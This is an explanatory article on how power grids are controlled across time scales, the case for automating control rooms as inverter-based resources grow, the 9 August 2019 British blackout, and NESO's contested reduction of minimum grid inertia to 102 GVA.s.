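# Faster grid dynamics, inverter-based resources and the automation of grid control rooms

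## How a power grid is controlled, from milliseconds to hours

A power grid connects power stations to the homes and businesses that use their electricity. The wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. A system operator maintains that match and keeps the transmission grid secure. System operators include NESO in Great Britain, AEMO in Australia, EirGrid in Ireland and ERCOT in Texas. NESO owns neither the power stations nor the lines, so it works through instructions, contracts and automatic devices.

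For most of the twentieth century, the power on these grids came from heavy rotating machines in large stations. Wind farms, solar parks and batteries, which connect through power electronics, are now replacing them. Disturbances develop faster on such a grid, and the control room has many more units to instruct. System operators give both changes as reasons to automate work that people have done by hand. But much of grid control has always been automatic, and the case for automation differs by time scale.

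### Frequency, voltage and the machines behind them

Alternating current completes 50 cycles a second in Europe and Australia and 60 in North America, a rate called the frequency. Frequency falls when consumers draw more power than generators supply, and rises when they draw less. NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* explains that the sudden loss of a generator, or of a cable to a neighbouring country, makes the frequency drop at once. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so one reading shows whether the whole system is in balance, but not where a problem is.

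Voltage is a local measure. It depends largely on reactive power, the part of the power flow that swings back and forth each cycle and sustains the electric and magnetic fields in lines, transformers and motors. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so one region can have dangerous voltages while the frequency is normal.

Grid frequency depends on the balance between generation and demand because of synchronous generators, the rotating machines in gas, coal, nuclear and hydro stations. Their rotors turn in step with the grid. If the grid takes more power from a generator than its turbine puts in, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning rotor, so the rotor slows and frequency falls. Inertia is the total energy stored in these rotors, in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA.s). With more inertia, frequency falls more slowly for the same loss of generation. Engineers track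 the speed of the fall as the rate of change of frequency (RoCoF), in hertz per second.

A solar park or a battery produces direct current, which an inverter turns into alternating current by rapid electronic switching. Neither has a rotating mass synchronized with the grid. A wind turbine does have a rotating mass, but in modern designs power electronics separate its rotation from the grid's frequency. Software therefore determines how these inverter-based resources respond to the grid. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the Newtonian mechanics of synchronous generators with inverters as programmable interfaces. An inverter can change its output much faster than a steam turbine can, but it supports the grid's frequency only if it is programmed to.

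Inverters come in two main designs. A grid-following inverter measures the voltage wave already present on the network and feeds in current in time with it. A grid-forming inverter produces its own voltage wave at its terminals, much as a synchronous generator does. A grid with no synchronous generators running would need some grid-forming equipment, because grid-following inverters rely on other equipment to produce the voltage wave.

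### From the first instant to the next day

When a large power station trips, meaning that it disconnects without warning, the remaining synchronous generators immediately fill the gap by giving up some of their rotational energy, which slows them down. This inertial response is a physical effect that requires no decision. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system independently doing what a human used to do. Calling the inertial response automation would stretch that definition, because humans never provided it.

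Primary control follows within seconds. Each participating generator has a governor, a device that senses the machine's speed and admits more steam, gas or water as the speed falls. The extra power is proportional to the drop in frequency, a rule called droop. The governor acts on a local measurement and needs no message from a control room. Primary control stops the frequency from falling further but leaves it below its target. Dall'Anese and colleagues trace the mechanism to the fly-ball governors that Christiaan Huygens invented in the seventeenth century and James Watt adopted for steam engines in the eighteenth. Grid-forming inverters are built around the same droop rule.

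Secondary control then brings the frequency back to target over tens of seconds to minutes. A central computer running automatic generation control calculates new set-points for many plants and sends them out, which also restores the agreed flows to neighbouring grids. Unlike a governor, this system depends on reliable communication between the centre and the plants, as Smart Grid Use Cases' *Frequency control* explains. Early alternating-current systems needed a good deal of manual intervention to keep generators running together, but the fast layers of control were automatic decades before wind and solar power mattered. According to Dall'Anese and colleagues, Nathan Cohn and Robert Brandt developed automatic generation control in the early to middle twentieth century, and it made large interconnected grids possible.

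According to Agora Energiewende's *Types of balancing reserves in response to real-time imbalances*, European grids move from containing a frequency deviation to restoring the frequency after about 30 seconds, and to slower replacement reserves after about 15 minutes. These times are reference points, and the stages are less distinct in real events. After a generator outage in continental Europe on 8 December 2004, for example, the frequencies in Switzerland and Greece swung in opposite directions while the system as a whole was recovering.

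People become involved midway through this sequence, when system operators restore frequency. European operators keep two kinds of reserve for this. A controller activates the faster kind automatically. For the slower kind, *FAQ from Stakeholder Workshops* explains that a person at each system operator decides whether the grid needs the reserve, and a shared European balancing platform then automatically selects the cheapest offers.

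The next layer is dispatch, which means telling units how much to produce or consume over the coming minutes. It replaces the reserves that the faster layers have used up and moves production to cheaper plants. Grids divide this work between people and software in different ways. AEMO's market system runs an optimiser that sets generators' output based on their bids. In Britain, companies schedule their own plants, and NESO corrects the result through the Balancing Mechanism, a market in which participants name a price for producing more or less. NESO's engineers have traditionally chosen among those offers and sent the instructions.

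Scheduling covers the hours before that, including the choice of which slow-starting stations to run. In Britain, companies make this choice. Woodhouse (2026), in *System Security in the Era of Renewables and Balancing*, notes that this gives NESO few chances to act early, so on windy days it takes most of its corrective actions in the balancing period, after companies have fixed their schedules. British market design has therefore pushed work towards real time, independently of any effect from inverters.

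The arrangement relies on each layer settling before the next, slower one does much. That separation suits inverters less well than it suited large synchronous generators. According to Dall'Anese and colleagues, inverters have been kept out of the slower layers because they are fast and their behaviour is often unknown. Some researchers would merge layers.

### What people do on a shift

NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?* describes the work of Britain's control centre by time horizon. Forecasters refine their demand estimate until a day ahead of real time. A strategy team plans from 24 hours to four hours ahead, checking which circuits and generators will be available. An energy team takes over for the last four hours and carries out the dispatch.

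Dimple Shastri, who worked in the energy team, described the job during the pandemic in NESO's *A day in the life of an Assistant National Balancing Engineer*. Two of the team's four members told power stations to raise or lower output, start up or shut down, one covering the north of the country and the other the south. They also had to keep the flow on each circuit within its limit, which restricted their choice of stations. The work was busier on days with a lot of wind and sun.

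Shastri's account also shows how engineers prepare the control layers that act too fast for people. They make the important decisions about the first seconds after a generator trips before the trip happens. They instruct selected stations to go on to frequency response, and those stations then adjust their output automatically. They also check that the system has enough inertia to withstand the loss of a large power station. They do this because the grid must be able to survive the next contingency, which is the sudden loss of a generator, line or large load. NESO sizes its reserve to the largest single source feeding the system at the time.

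If frequency rose to 50.15, 50.2 or 50.25 hertz, the northern and southern engineers each had to manually take 150 megawatts off the system, at the same time and without consulting each other. If that was not enough, they each took off another 150. Software could follow the same rule, because the threshold and the amount were fixed in advance. But a person following it might add something, such as noticing that the frequency reading is wrong.

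Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026) studied AEMO's control rooms in *Australian Research in Power Systems Transition (AR-PST) Topic 3 Stage 5*. AEMO runs the grid of eastern and southern Australia from two linked rooms, with two engineers always on shift in each. Every desk has seven screens and a telephone with speed-dial buttons. The researchers counted 28 applications in training scenarios, 10 to 12 of them in heavy use. They also fitted two staff members with eye-tracking glasses and followed them through simulated events. One participant switched fourteen times between ten windows during the two and a half minutes spent investigating the trip of one line.

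The recording covers only two people in a training room, who arranged their screens quite differently, so it cannot establish how engineers work in general. Much of their effort went into finding information and the right procedure in systems that had little connection to each other. They also had to divide their attention between the screens and calls with outside partners. At the end of a shift, engineers passed on the situation through informal verbal summaries and their own notes. Some of the time pressure in a control room comes from its tools, and better displays would relieve that part without giving software any authority. NESO's *Future Operator Console* project is working on this, starting from the observation that the present way of showing information tends to encourage reactive behaviour.

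### Too fast, or too many

The first argument for automation is that events now develop faster than a person can notice them, understand them and respond. ERCOT's white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) makes a mild form of this argument, saying that engineers must respond quickly to changes in demand and generation, so machine learning should give them recommendations that help them decide faster. Recommendations save only the time a person would have spent working out the answer, because the person still has to read them and act. An event that is over in two seconds leaves no time for that and needs an automatic device, which is why governors exist. The speed argument therefore matters mainly for events that last from tens of seconds to several minutes, where people still make many of the decisions.

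The second argument is the number of generating units, and it holds even if no single event is fast. Britain's old dispatch algorithm dates from a time when fewer than 40 large units supplied the power, according to Smith Institute's *National Grid ESO*, an account of work for NESO's predecessor. The replacement algorithm must handle hundreds of smaller units. No engineer can compare that many every few minutes and telephone the cheapest.

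Engineers also have more to monitor. Energy Innovation Basecamp's *How can we effectively visualise the extensive data* (2026), a problem statement from Britain's network companies, lists inertia, system strength (roughly, how firmly the grid holds its voltage wave during a disturbance) and oscillations among the quantities that engineers must now follow more regularly. It adds that new software that searches for better ways to route power through the network will give each engineer many more options to consider. Automation that only advises engineers can therefore increase the amount of information they have to handle.

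System operators often don't distinguish between having less time to act and having more decisions to make. AEMO (2023) asked how to keep the grid secure with more connections, more devices, more data and "less time to respond to external events", and concluded that manual activity had to decline. The two problems need different remedies. If there are many decisions but enough time, a person can approve them in batches, or handle the unusual ones and leave the routine ones to software, but waiting for approval defeats the purpose when time is short.

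### Four levels of authority

"Automation" covers everything from a better forecast to a device that disconnects a city, so it helps to say how much authority the software has over a given action. Four levels are enough for grid control:

1. The software advises. It shows risks or possible actions, and the engineer chooses one and carries it out.
2. The software proposes and waits. It prepares a complete instruction and sends it only once an engineer approves.
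3. The software acts unless stopped. It announces an action and goes ahead after a set time if no engineer objects.
4. The software acts and reports. The engineer learns of the action afterwards, and can change the settings or switch the function off.

Whether the software is advisory or closed-loop depends on what happens if the engineer does nothing. At the first two levels, no action is taken, so the software is advisory. At the third level the action goes ahead, and at the fourth it has already happened. Both are closed-loop control, in which the system measures, decides and acts without a person approving each step. Governors have always worked at the fourth level, although early ones did not report their actions.

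Other fields classify automation differently. In the classic treatment, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separate gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, since a designer can automate each to a different degree. They also warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), who include staff of the Dutch and French grid companies, use three modes: full human control with AI assistance, joint decision-making, and full AI control. They place GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a transmission control room, in the first and most cautious mode. It offers engineers several plans for relieving an overloaded line, with the advantages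 and drawbacks of each, and the engineers decide what to do and carry it out.

Tasks within a control room can be automated to different levels. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) describes a stage of partial automation in which ground software fixes its own faults without approval but submits mission plans to people. Grids already mix levels in this way, and AEMO's *Operations Technology Roadmap* (2022) envisages more of it. In that plan, most processes are automated, engineers work further ahead of real time, using forecasts to assess risks, and manual backup is always available.

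At the third level, the engineer's right to stop an action is a real check only if the engineer has time to see the announcement, understand it and judge it. Ten minutes is enough, but with only three seconds the software is in practice operating at the fourth level, even if it is documented as third-level.

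## How fast disturbances unfold and how fast people can respond

When a power station trips, the time available for anyone to act depends on how fast the frequency falls. A short formula gives the rate at the start:

RoCoF = (lost power × nominal frequency) ÷ (2 × stored energy)

The stored energy is the grid's inertia, and the formula gives the rate at which the remaining rotors must slow to supply the missing power. The factor of 2 appears because a rotor's energy rises with the square of its speed. A rotor that slows by 1 per cent therefore gives up about 2 per cent of its energy.

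If Britain suddenly lost 1.8 GW of generation while the system had 140 GVA.s of inertia, the frequency would start to fall at 1.8 × 50 ÷ (2 × 140), or about 0.32 hertz per second. In England and Wales, load shedding, the automatic disconnection of customers, begins at 48.8 hertz, 1.2 hertz below normal. If nothing responded to the loss, the frequency would reach that level in 3.7 seconds. The table repeats the calculation for two lower levels of inertia.

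| Inertia | Initial RoCoF | Time to reach 48.8 Hz with no response |
|---|---|---|
| 140 GVA.s | 0.32 Hz per second | 3.7 seconds |
| 120 GVA.s | 0.38 Hz per second | 3.2 seconds |
| 102 GVA.s | 0.44 Hz per second | 2.7 seconds |

According to Current±'s *NESO launches consultation on Frequency Risk and Control Report*, Britain cut its minimum inertia from 140 to 120 GVA.s in 2023, and NESO recommended 102 GVA.s in 2025. In practice, frequency would take longer to fall than a calculation based on inertia alone would show, because governors and batteries start adding power almost at once and motors draw slightly less as they slow.

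No engineer could act in time at any of these levels of inertia. In less than four seconds, a person would have to see the fall, choose a unit and send an instruction, and the unit would then have to change its output. Going from 140 to 102 GVA.s shortens the fall by one second, which makes no difference to engineers but matters a great deal for automatic devices. In 2019 primary response, the faster of Britain's two main automatic services, had ten seconds to reach its full output, according to ESO's *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019). That would be too slow for a fall that takes three seconds. Lower inertia is therefore a good argument for faster devices, but it doesn't by itself remove any task that engineers were doing.

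Inertia affects how engineers prepare for a trip. In 2019 their software calculated how much response the grid needed in each five-minute block, based on demand, inertia and the largest loss a single fault could cause.

### The first 76 seconds of 9 August 2019

Over a million customers in Britain lost power on the afternoon of Friday 9 August 2019. *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), by NESO's predecessor National Grid ESO, gives a timeline compiled from ESO's own records and those of the companies involved. Inertia was 210 GVA.s, about twice the minimum NESO recommended six years later. The control room had arranged enough automatic response to cover a loss of 1,000 MW.

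At 16:52:33 lightning struck a high-voltage line north of London. Protection devices disconnected the line within 74 milliseconds, and another device reconnected it 20 seconds later. Lightning strikes on the network are common and rarely cause trouble, but this time three sets of generators stopped producing within about a second:

- Small generators on local networks, about 150 MW in total, disconnected because their protection treats a sudden shift in the voltage wave as a sign that they have become separated from the main grid.
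- The Hornsea offshore wind farm dropped from 799 MW to 62 MW in about a tenth of a second, after its control software became unstable.
- A 244 MW steam turbine at Little Barford, a gas-fired power station, tripped because its speed sensors disagreed.

These losses came to 1,131 MW. With 210 GVA.s of inertia, the formula gives a fall of 0.135 hertz per second, just above the 0.125 at which relays would disconnect about 2 GW of small generators. Without the 150 MW that disconnected first, the rate would have been about 0.117. The formula gives only an average for the whole grid, and the rate differs from place to place in the first moments, so it can't show exactly which relays would have operated. The *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by the energy regulator Ofgem, puts the loss of small generators through these relays at 350 to 430 MW.

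Five weeks earlier, on 1 July, the cable from Belgium had failed while delivering 1,000 MW, with inertia at 201 GVA.s. The formula gives 0.124 hertz per second for that loss, just under the relay setting, and the frequency stayed above 49.5 hertz.

By this point on 9 August, the total loss had reached nearly 1,500 MW, one and a half times what the control room had covered. Batteries, generators and other contracted units were already responding automatically. They had delivered at least 650 MW after about ten seconds, and they stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 hertz after 25 seconds. Some delivered less than they were contracted to. ESO could check about nine-tenths of the primary response, and 89 per cent of that was delivered.

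The frequency had recovered to 49.2 hertz when, 58 seconds after the lightning, a gas turbine at Little Barford tripped on high steam pressure, removing another 210 MW. The automatic response was already in full use, so the frequency fell again. At 49 hertz, protection systems disconnected more small generators. At 76 seconds the frequency reached 48.8 hertz, and relays on the local networks disconnected 892 MW of demand, by Ofgem's later count. The frequency was back above 48.8 hertz within 200 milliseconds. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review for the British government, points out that this was only the first of nine stages of load shedding.

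This step relieved the transmission grid by only about 350 MW, because about 550 MW of small generation disconnected at about the same moment. Investigators could not fully explain why. By then the grid had lost at least 1,990 MW, more than in the worked example. Frequency still took 76 seconds to fall to 48.8 hertz, instead of a few seconds, because the losses came in steps and the automatic response had filled much of the gap.

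Engineers had little part in this. The control room began instructing reserve units during the minute after 16:53, between about 27 and 86 seconds after the lightning. Its instructions totalled 400 MW.

### The next 45 minutes

The first human action whose exact time is known made the power shortage worse. Staff at Little Barford manually shut down the remaining gas turbine 85 seconds after the lightning, and less than half a minute after the other gas turbine had tripped, because steam pressure was too high. They were protecting the plant and the people in it. The shutdown removed another 187 MW, which the load shedding absorbed.

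At 16:54:20, 107 seconds after the lightning, the control room began instructing generators to restore the frequency. ESO reports that its control-room actions totalled 1,240 MW. The frequency was back at 50 hertz by 16:57:15, less than five minutes after the lightning. The control room's actions also gave the grid a new margin against another trip.

Reconnecting customers took longer and required telephone calls between the control room and the local network companies. The first report of disconnected customers came in at 16:56. The control room gave the instructions to reconnect between 16:58 and 17:16, and the last company finished at 17:37. Engineers were reconnecting demand gradually on purpose, but the phone calls also added some delay. The company that owns the transmission lines in England and Wales received electronic alarms in its own control room showing that load shedding had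 happened, and confirming it by phone with everyone involved took eight minutes.

Two local network companies also made mistakes at this stage, reconnecting customers before they had the required instruction. Ofgem said this could have jeopardised the recovery. Automatic protection had shut down 29 trains when the frequency fell below 49 hertz, and 22 of them could not restart until a technician reset them.

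Quicker instructions could not have prevented the load shedding, because the grid needed more fast reserve. The frequency stopped falling at 49.1 hertz, and 51 seconds later it reached 48.8. An engineer could plausibly have sent an instruction in that time. But the instruction would have helped only if the unit receiving it could also produce power within those 51 seconds, and ESO had already used all of its automatic response, including 472 MW of batteries.

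Ørsted, which operates Hornsea, later found that the wind farm's reactive power output had oscillated ten minutes before the lightning, after a voltage change of only 2 per cent. The oscillation died away without disconnecting anything. Ten minutes would have been long enough to reduce the wind farm's output as a precaution, if anyone had noticed the oscillation and recognised it as a warning.

### How long people take

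Operating rules allow people much more time than the events of 9 August did. North American reliability standards give system operators 15 minutes to rebalance supply and demand after the sudden loss of a generator, and up to 30 minutes to bring the grid back within a limit whose breach could lead to cascading failures. Australia's National Electricity Rules set AEMO a target of returning the grid to a secure state within 30 minutes of a contingency. ESO explains that secondary response, the slower of Britain's two automatic services in 2019, had to reach its required output within 30 seconds and hold it for another 30 minutes. This also gave engineers time to find a replacement.

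These windows are limits on how long the rules allow the grid to stay weakened, and they don't measure how fast engineers work. An engineer who needs the full 30 minutes leaves the grid exposed to a second contingency throughout.

The eye-tracking study at AEMO is one of the few direct measurements of engineers at work. Goodwin and colleagues, at Monash University, recorded one training day with two participants, a control-room engineer with about two years' experience and a specialist with five. The pair worked through three scenarios together, each lasting about an hour. The first was an ordinary day with minor faults, the second a shortage of reserves in New South Wales, and the third a series of unexpected events that required a faster response. The researchers combined the eye-tracking data with video, their own notes and questionnaires about workload. They also spent a day in the live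 control room, where confidentiality rules prevented them from recording.

In the first scenario, the more experienced of the two participants spent two and a half minutes investigating a line trip and switched fourteen times between ten windows. The windows belonged to four applications, so much of the switching was between views in the same software. In a longer stretch of six and a half minutes, the same participant switched twelve times while investigating an alarm and dealing with constraints, the limits that the market software must respect when it sets generators' output. The other participant looked at a different mix of displays during the line trip, partly because the two had divided the work.

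Neither figure is a reaction time. The first scenario put participants under no particular time pressure, and in an emergency they might have moved faster or made more errors. The researchers analysed only about five minutes of the third scenario, the one closest to a real emergency, and they did not time the participants' searches for the right procedure. Goodwin and colleagues say their findings can be generalised to other control rooms. That is plausible for the broad complaint about disconnected software, which AEMO's staff confirmed, but much less so for the timings, which come from one person on one day.

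In August 2025 the researchers also held a two-and-a-half-hour online workshop to ask what people in control rooms want. The ten AEMO participants, who included engineers, managers and trainers, asked for software that would filter alarms, help with shift handovers and suggest the right procedure. They wanted it to automate routine tasks but also wanted to keep human oversight, with AI supporting rather than replacing engineers' judgement. One resulting proposal was for software that would open the relevant procedure as soon as an engineer investigates an alarm, highlight the recommended step and wait for the engineer to confirm it. AEMO's representatives rated this a high priority.

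The workshop is useful evidence of what AEMO's staff would accept, but not of whether oversight works at a given speed, because nobody tested an engineer supervising such a tool. People whose jobs are at stake may also value oversight for reasons other than its effect on the grid, though they also know best how often the software is wrong.

### From tens of seconds to a few minutes

Much of the 9 August event fell in the range of tens of seconds to a few minutes, where it is unclear whether people can respond fast enough. The sequence from lightning to load shedding took about half as long as the line-trip investigation in the training room.

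Whether an engineer can respond fast enough in this band depends largely on how much they have to find out first. When the frequency is low, an engineer can call on reserve without knowing which power station failed. The British control room did this within about a minute and a half. A line trip takes more work, because the engineer has to identify the line, check what has become overloaded and find the right procedure. Voltage problems like those in the 2025 Iberian blackout also need this kind of investigation.

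The actions that engineers can take quickly enough tend to follow a simple rule, like the fixed 150-megawatt cuts that British engineers made when frequency rose. These actions are also the easiest to automate, which weakens the case for keeping people in charge of the fastest decisions. Decisions that need investigation are harder to automate.

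## Estimating inertia and setting a minimum

Before anything trips, control room operators need to know how much inertia the grid has. No instrument measures this directly, so engineers estimate it. Inertia is energy that stays in a machine's rotor until the frequency changes, so a power meter, which measures the energy leaving the machine, does not register it. The total is also spread over thousands of machines, many of which the system operator cannot monitor.

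### Methods of estimation

The usual method is to add up the large machines that are running. Each has an inertia constant, which is the number of seconds for which its stored energy could supply its full rated power. Multiplying the constant by the rating gives the stored energy. Take a small grid with three machines:

- a gas unit rated at 600 MVA with a constant of 5 seconds, which stores 3 GVA.s
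- a nuclear unit rated at 700 MVA with a constant of 6 seconds, which stores 4.2 GVA.s
- a hydro unit rated at 100 MVA with a constant of 3 seconds, which stores 0.3 GVA.s

The total is 7.5 GVA.s, however much power the connected units produce. The gas unit contributes 3 GVA.s at full or half power, and nothing once it disconnects.

The count misses motors in factories and small generators on local networks. NESO calls their contribution demand inertia and estimates it from past disturbances by solving the RoCoF formula for inertia. If the frequency starts to fall at 0.125 hertz per second after a loss of 1 GW, the grid had 1 × 50 ÷ (2 × 0.125), or 200 GVA.s, of inertia. NESO subtracts the inertia of the large machines it knows were running and attributes the rest to demand. The results vary from event to event, and NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026)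 says the control room uses a value that 95 per cent of the sampled events exceeded. A higher value would risk overstating the inertia, while a lower one would make NESO pay for inertia it does not need.

Estimating inertia from a disturbance is also prone to error. The analyst has to know how much power the grid lost, and small generators can disconnect without anyone recording it. For 9 August 2019, an analyst who missed the first 150 MW lost from small generators would have estimated the inertia at about 182 GVA.s instead of 210. The initial rate of fall in frequency is also hard to isolate, because the frequency no longer depends on inertia alone once batteries start responding. Batteries in NESO's fastest service must start within 0.55 seconds and usually start sooner.

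In *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions and the Frequency Risk and Control*, an independent review for Ofgem, Bell (2026) objects that NESO appears to use a single demand factor for all conditions. The demand NESO sees is consumption minus the output of small generators, so it can be the same on a sunny afternoon and a winter night even though quite different machines are running. Bell accepts that one low value could be safe, provided NESO publishes the evidence for it.

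Two other methods don't have to wait for a power station to trip. One uses the small fluctuations in frequency that are always present because supply and demand never match exactly. Instruments record these fluctuations along with changes in power flow, and software estimates the inertia from the relationship between them. Automatic controls react to the same fluctuations, which complicates the estimate. NESO's contracted batteries begin to respond when the frequency is only 0.015 hertz from its target, so the software has to separate their effect from that of the rotors.

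The other method is to inject a test signal. A device such as a battery sends pulses of known size into the grid, and sensitive instruments measure how the frequency responds. On a grid with 120 GVA.s of inertia, a 5 MW pulse changes the frequency by only about a thousandth of a hertz per second, so the measuring system has to average many pulses to separate the signal from the noise. Reactive Technologies, which has built such a system, owns about 40 measuring devices across Britain, and Bell understands that NESO has access to their data.

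The accuracy of inertia measurements and estimates remains poorly documented. A NESO project described by the Energy Networks Association compared commercial inertia meters with NESO's own estimates, using reference instruments from the National Physical Laboratory. It started from the premise that there was no standard way to measure inertia. The project quantified the accuracy of both the meters and the estimates, but its public summary omits the figures. According to the summary, checking a measurement is delayed because it requires the size of the power loss, which NESO publishes three to four months after the event.

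This uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether NESO keeps inertia above its own minimum. A commentary published by KeyFacts Energy argues that NESO regularly falls short and doesn't know the true figure even afterwards. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) says inertia always stayed above the minimum. Both rely on estimates. If NESO's allowance for demand is as cautious as NESO says, a small estimated shortfall may not be real, but the critic is right that nobody can check this against a direct measurement.

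### From an estimate to an operating rule

NESO sets a minimum level of inertia, and engineers must raise inertia if the expected level is below it. A day ahead, NESO's software uses forecast conditions to calculate how much automatic response the grid will need. The control room reruns the same frequency model in real time to check whether the grid needs more.

They start with machines under contract. Many of these are synchronous condensers, which spin in step with the grid but generate no power. Global Transmission reports five contracts that together supply 7.3 GVA.s from October 2026 to September 2027. NESO agreed further contracts for six synchronous condensers and two grid-forming batteries in December 2026, according to Pattanaik (2026) in *NESO announces new battery and stability deals targeting $11bn saving*.

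When the contracted machines are all in use, engineers turn on gas power stations through the Balancing Mechanism. These add unwanted power as well as inertia, so a wind farm usually has to produce less. In NESO's cost model, as Bell describes it, a gas unit runs at 250 MW for £112.50 per megawatt-hour, and cutting wind output by the same amount costs another £42.50 per megawatt-hour. The total is £38,750 an hour for each gas unit. If each unit stored 3 GVA.s, as in the example above, raising inertia by 18 GVA.s would take six units, cost £232,500 an hour and replace 1,500 MW of wind power with gas.

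In August 2026 NESO (2026) proposed a cheaper last resort, a service that would pay owners to spin their machines without generating power. Owners would declare their machines available and set a price. A machine would have up to 30 minutes to start after an instruction, so engineers would have to foresee the shortage.

An operator can also leave the inertia as it is and reduce the largest possible loss. If the biggest single source is a cable importing 1,000 MW, reducing the import to 800 MW cuts the RoCoF after a trip by a fifth. The operator can also buy more fast response, which leaves the initial RoCoF unchanged but stops the fall in frequency sooner. Fast response has become so cheap in Britain that the whole argument about the minimum level of inertia is based on it.

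### Britain's move from 140 to 102 GVA.s

Ofgem approved cutting the minimum inertia from 140 to 120 GVA.s in June 2023, but NESO delayed the change because of unexplained oscillations on the grid that summer. It lowered the minimum to 130 GVA.s on 28 February 2024 and to 120 GVA.s on 19 June. According to NESO, the change had saved over £200 million by January 2025 without any increase in frequency events. Oscillations recurred in Scotland in 2024. One episode happened at 125.6 GVA.s, close to the minimum, but the others happened when inertia was much higher, and NESO found no correlation between inertia and the oscillations.

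The next figure, 102, comes from a short calculation. NESO wants the grid to survive a loss of 1,800 MW, the size it expects once the Hinkley Point C nuclear station connects, with a RoCoF of no more than 0.5 hertz per second. That requires 1.8 × 50 ÷ (2 × 0.5), or 90 GVA.s, after the trip. The lost unit would take about 12 GVA.s of its own inertia with it, so the grid needs 102 beforehand. (Counting that unit's inertia as still present gives the lower RoCoF of 0.44.)

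A limit of 0.5 hertz per second would have been too risky in 2019, when many small generators still had relays set to 0.125. Since then a national programme has paid owners to change their relays. NESO now allows for 126 MW at the 0.125 setting, including a margin for uncertainty, and 190 MW at 0.5. Most relays are set to 1 hertz per second, and at 102 GVA.s it would take a loss of about 3.3 GW to reach that rate.

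NESO compared four possible floors. The costs below cover inertia and all frequency response for a year.

| Minimum inertia | Yearly cost | Frequency falls below 49.2 Hz | Frequency falls below 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 GVA.s | £524 million | once in 7.40 years | once in 26.09 years |
| 120 GVA.s | £266 million | once in 7.28 years | once in 25.89 years |
| 110 GVA.s | £198 million | once in 7.25 years | once in 25.83 years |
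| 102 GVA.s | £170 million | once in 7.24 years | once in 25.83 years |

Lowering the minimum from 120 to 102 GVA.s would save £96 million a year with almost no change in risk. The risk barely changes because the model adds fast response as inertia falls, enough to cover the loss of any single unit at every inertia level. NESO estimates this extra response would cost about £22,000 a year. The remaining risk is mostly that several units fail at about the same time, and a loss large enough to break the limit at 102 GVA.s would generally break it at 120 as well.

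So the risk figures depend much less on the floor than on how often NESO expects such multiple failures. A year earlier, NESO estimated that grid frequency would fall below 49.2 hertz once in 27 years. It then reviewed the events of 2019 to 2024 and raised its estimate for one class of multiple failure from once in 20 years to once in 1.3 years, and the estimated risk of falling below 49.2 hertz rose to about once in 7 years. For the largest multiple failures, NESO calculates a rate of once in 272 years from the data but assumes once in 30 years to be safe. That assumption accounts for most of the load-shedding risk in the last column.

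NESO also proposed to hold 200 MW of fast response beyond what single failures require, for £3.2 million a year. It estimated that this would reduce the risk of the frequency falling below 49.2 hertz from once in 7 years to once in 23. But NESO was already holding an extra 100 MW, which corresponds to a risk of about once in 13 years in its table, so the improvement on existing practice is smaller.

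### The disputed evidence

Seven organisations answered NESO's consultation in spring 2025. Two agreed with the lower minimum but wanted a slower change, two were worried about differences between regions, one strongly disagreed, and two took no position. The industry panel that oversees the security standard then voted four in favour with three abstentions. Ofgem ran a second consultation that summer and received 15 responses. Bell counts six of them in favour and nine against. Many respondents objected to the pace, because NESO planned to keep the minimum at 110 GVA.s for only five weeks before lowering it to 102.

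Ofgem also commissioned the review by Keith Bell, a professor of power systems at the University of Strathclyde, who completed it in January 2026. Bell's main technical criticism is that the frequency model treats the whole of Britain as a single point, so it cannot show relays disconnecting generators or customers in one region and not in another. He considers a single-point model useful for comparing options quickly, as long as cautious assumptions account for the regional effects. It was not clear from NESO's documents whether it had made such assumptions.

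There was also little evidence that the model matches reality. NESO had published simulations of three real events. The simulation of the March 2025 event followed the recorded frequency closely, and that of a 2023 event did so fairly closely. For 9 August 2019, the simulated frequency fell much lower than the real one. The simulation assumed present-day response services instead of those of 2019, but the report did not fully explain the difference. Inertia in the three events ranged from 172 to 276 GVA.s, so even a perfect match would have been indirect evidence about a grid running at 102 GVA.s.

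Bell was asked whether once in 23 years was a credible figure, but could not tell from what NESO had published. Bell also gave little weight to an earlier audit by the consultancy Accenture, which had checked only whether NESO followed its own process, not whether the process was sound. Load shedding was another gap. When it operates, it also cuts off small generators on the same local networks, as happened in 2019, and NESO's last full review of the scheme dates from 2001.

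Bell still did not oppose the lower minimum of 102 GVA.s or conclude that it would be too risky. He argued that any store of energy can serve the same purpose as inertia if it is large enough and acts quickly enough. Unlike rotors, batteries must measure a change before they respond, and they can supply no more energy once they are empty. Bell wanted NESO to examine those differences more closely.

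### Ofgem's two decisions

On 12 December 2025, while Bell's review was still in draft, Ofgem declined to approve the proposal. Its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025) directed that the recommendations "should not be made at this time", mainly because NESO had not explained its assumptions in enough detail. NESO had until 31 March 2026 to supply better evidence and a new plan for the transition.

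NESO replied in part that a second consultancy had rebuilt the frequency model in different software and obtained the same results. This shows that NESO's program solves its equations correctly, but not that one set of equations describes the whole country well enough. NESO made a more substantial concession in its new transition plan, under which it would hold the floor at 110 GVA.s for at least ten weeks before lowering it to 102. That is long enough for each shift team to work two separate weeks under the new rule. NESO would return to the previous floor if serious problems appeared.

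Before a stage is passed, NESO wants at least 20 half-hour periods in the new range of inertia and at least one disturbance with a RoCoF of 0.125 hertz per second or more. These tests are modest, because 20 periods are only ten hours of operation and, at 110 GVA.s, a loss of 550 MW is enough to produce that RoCoF. The floor is meant to cover a loss of 1,800 MW, more than three times as large.

Ofgem approved the policy on 28 May 2026, accepting in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) that NESO had now explained its assumptions sufficiently. Ofgem also corrected the figure it had given in December for the risk under the existing floor, from once in 23 years to once in 7.3 years.

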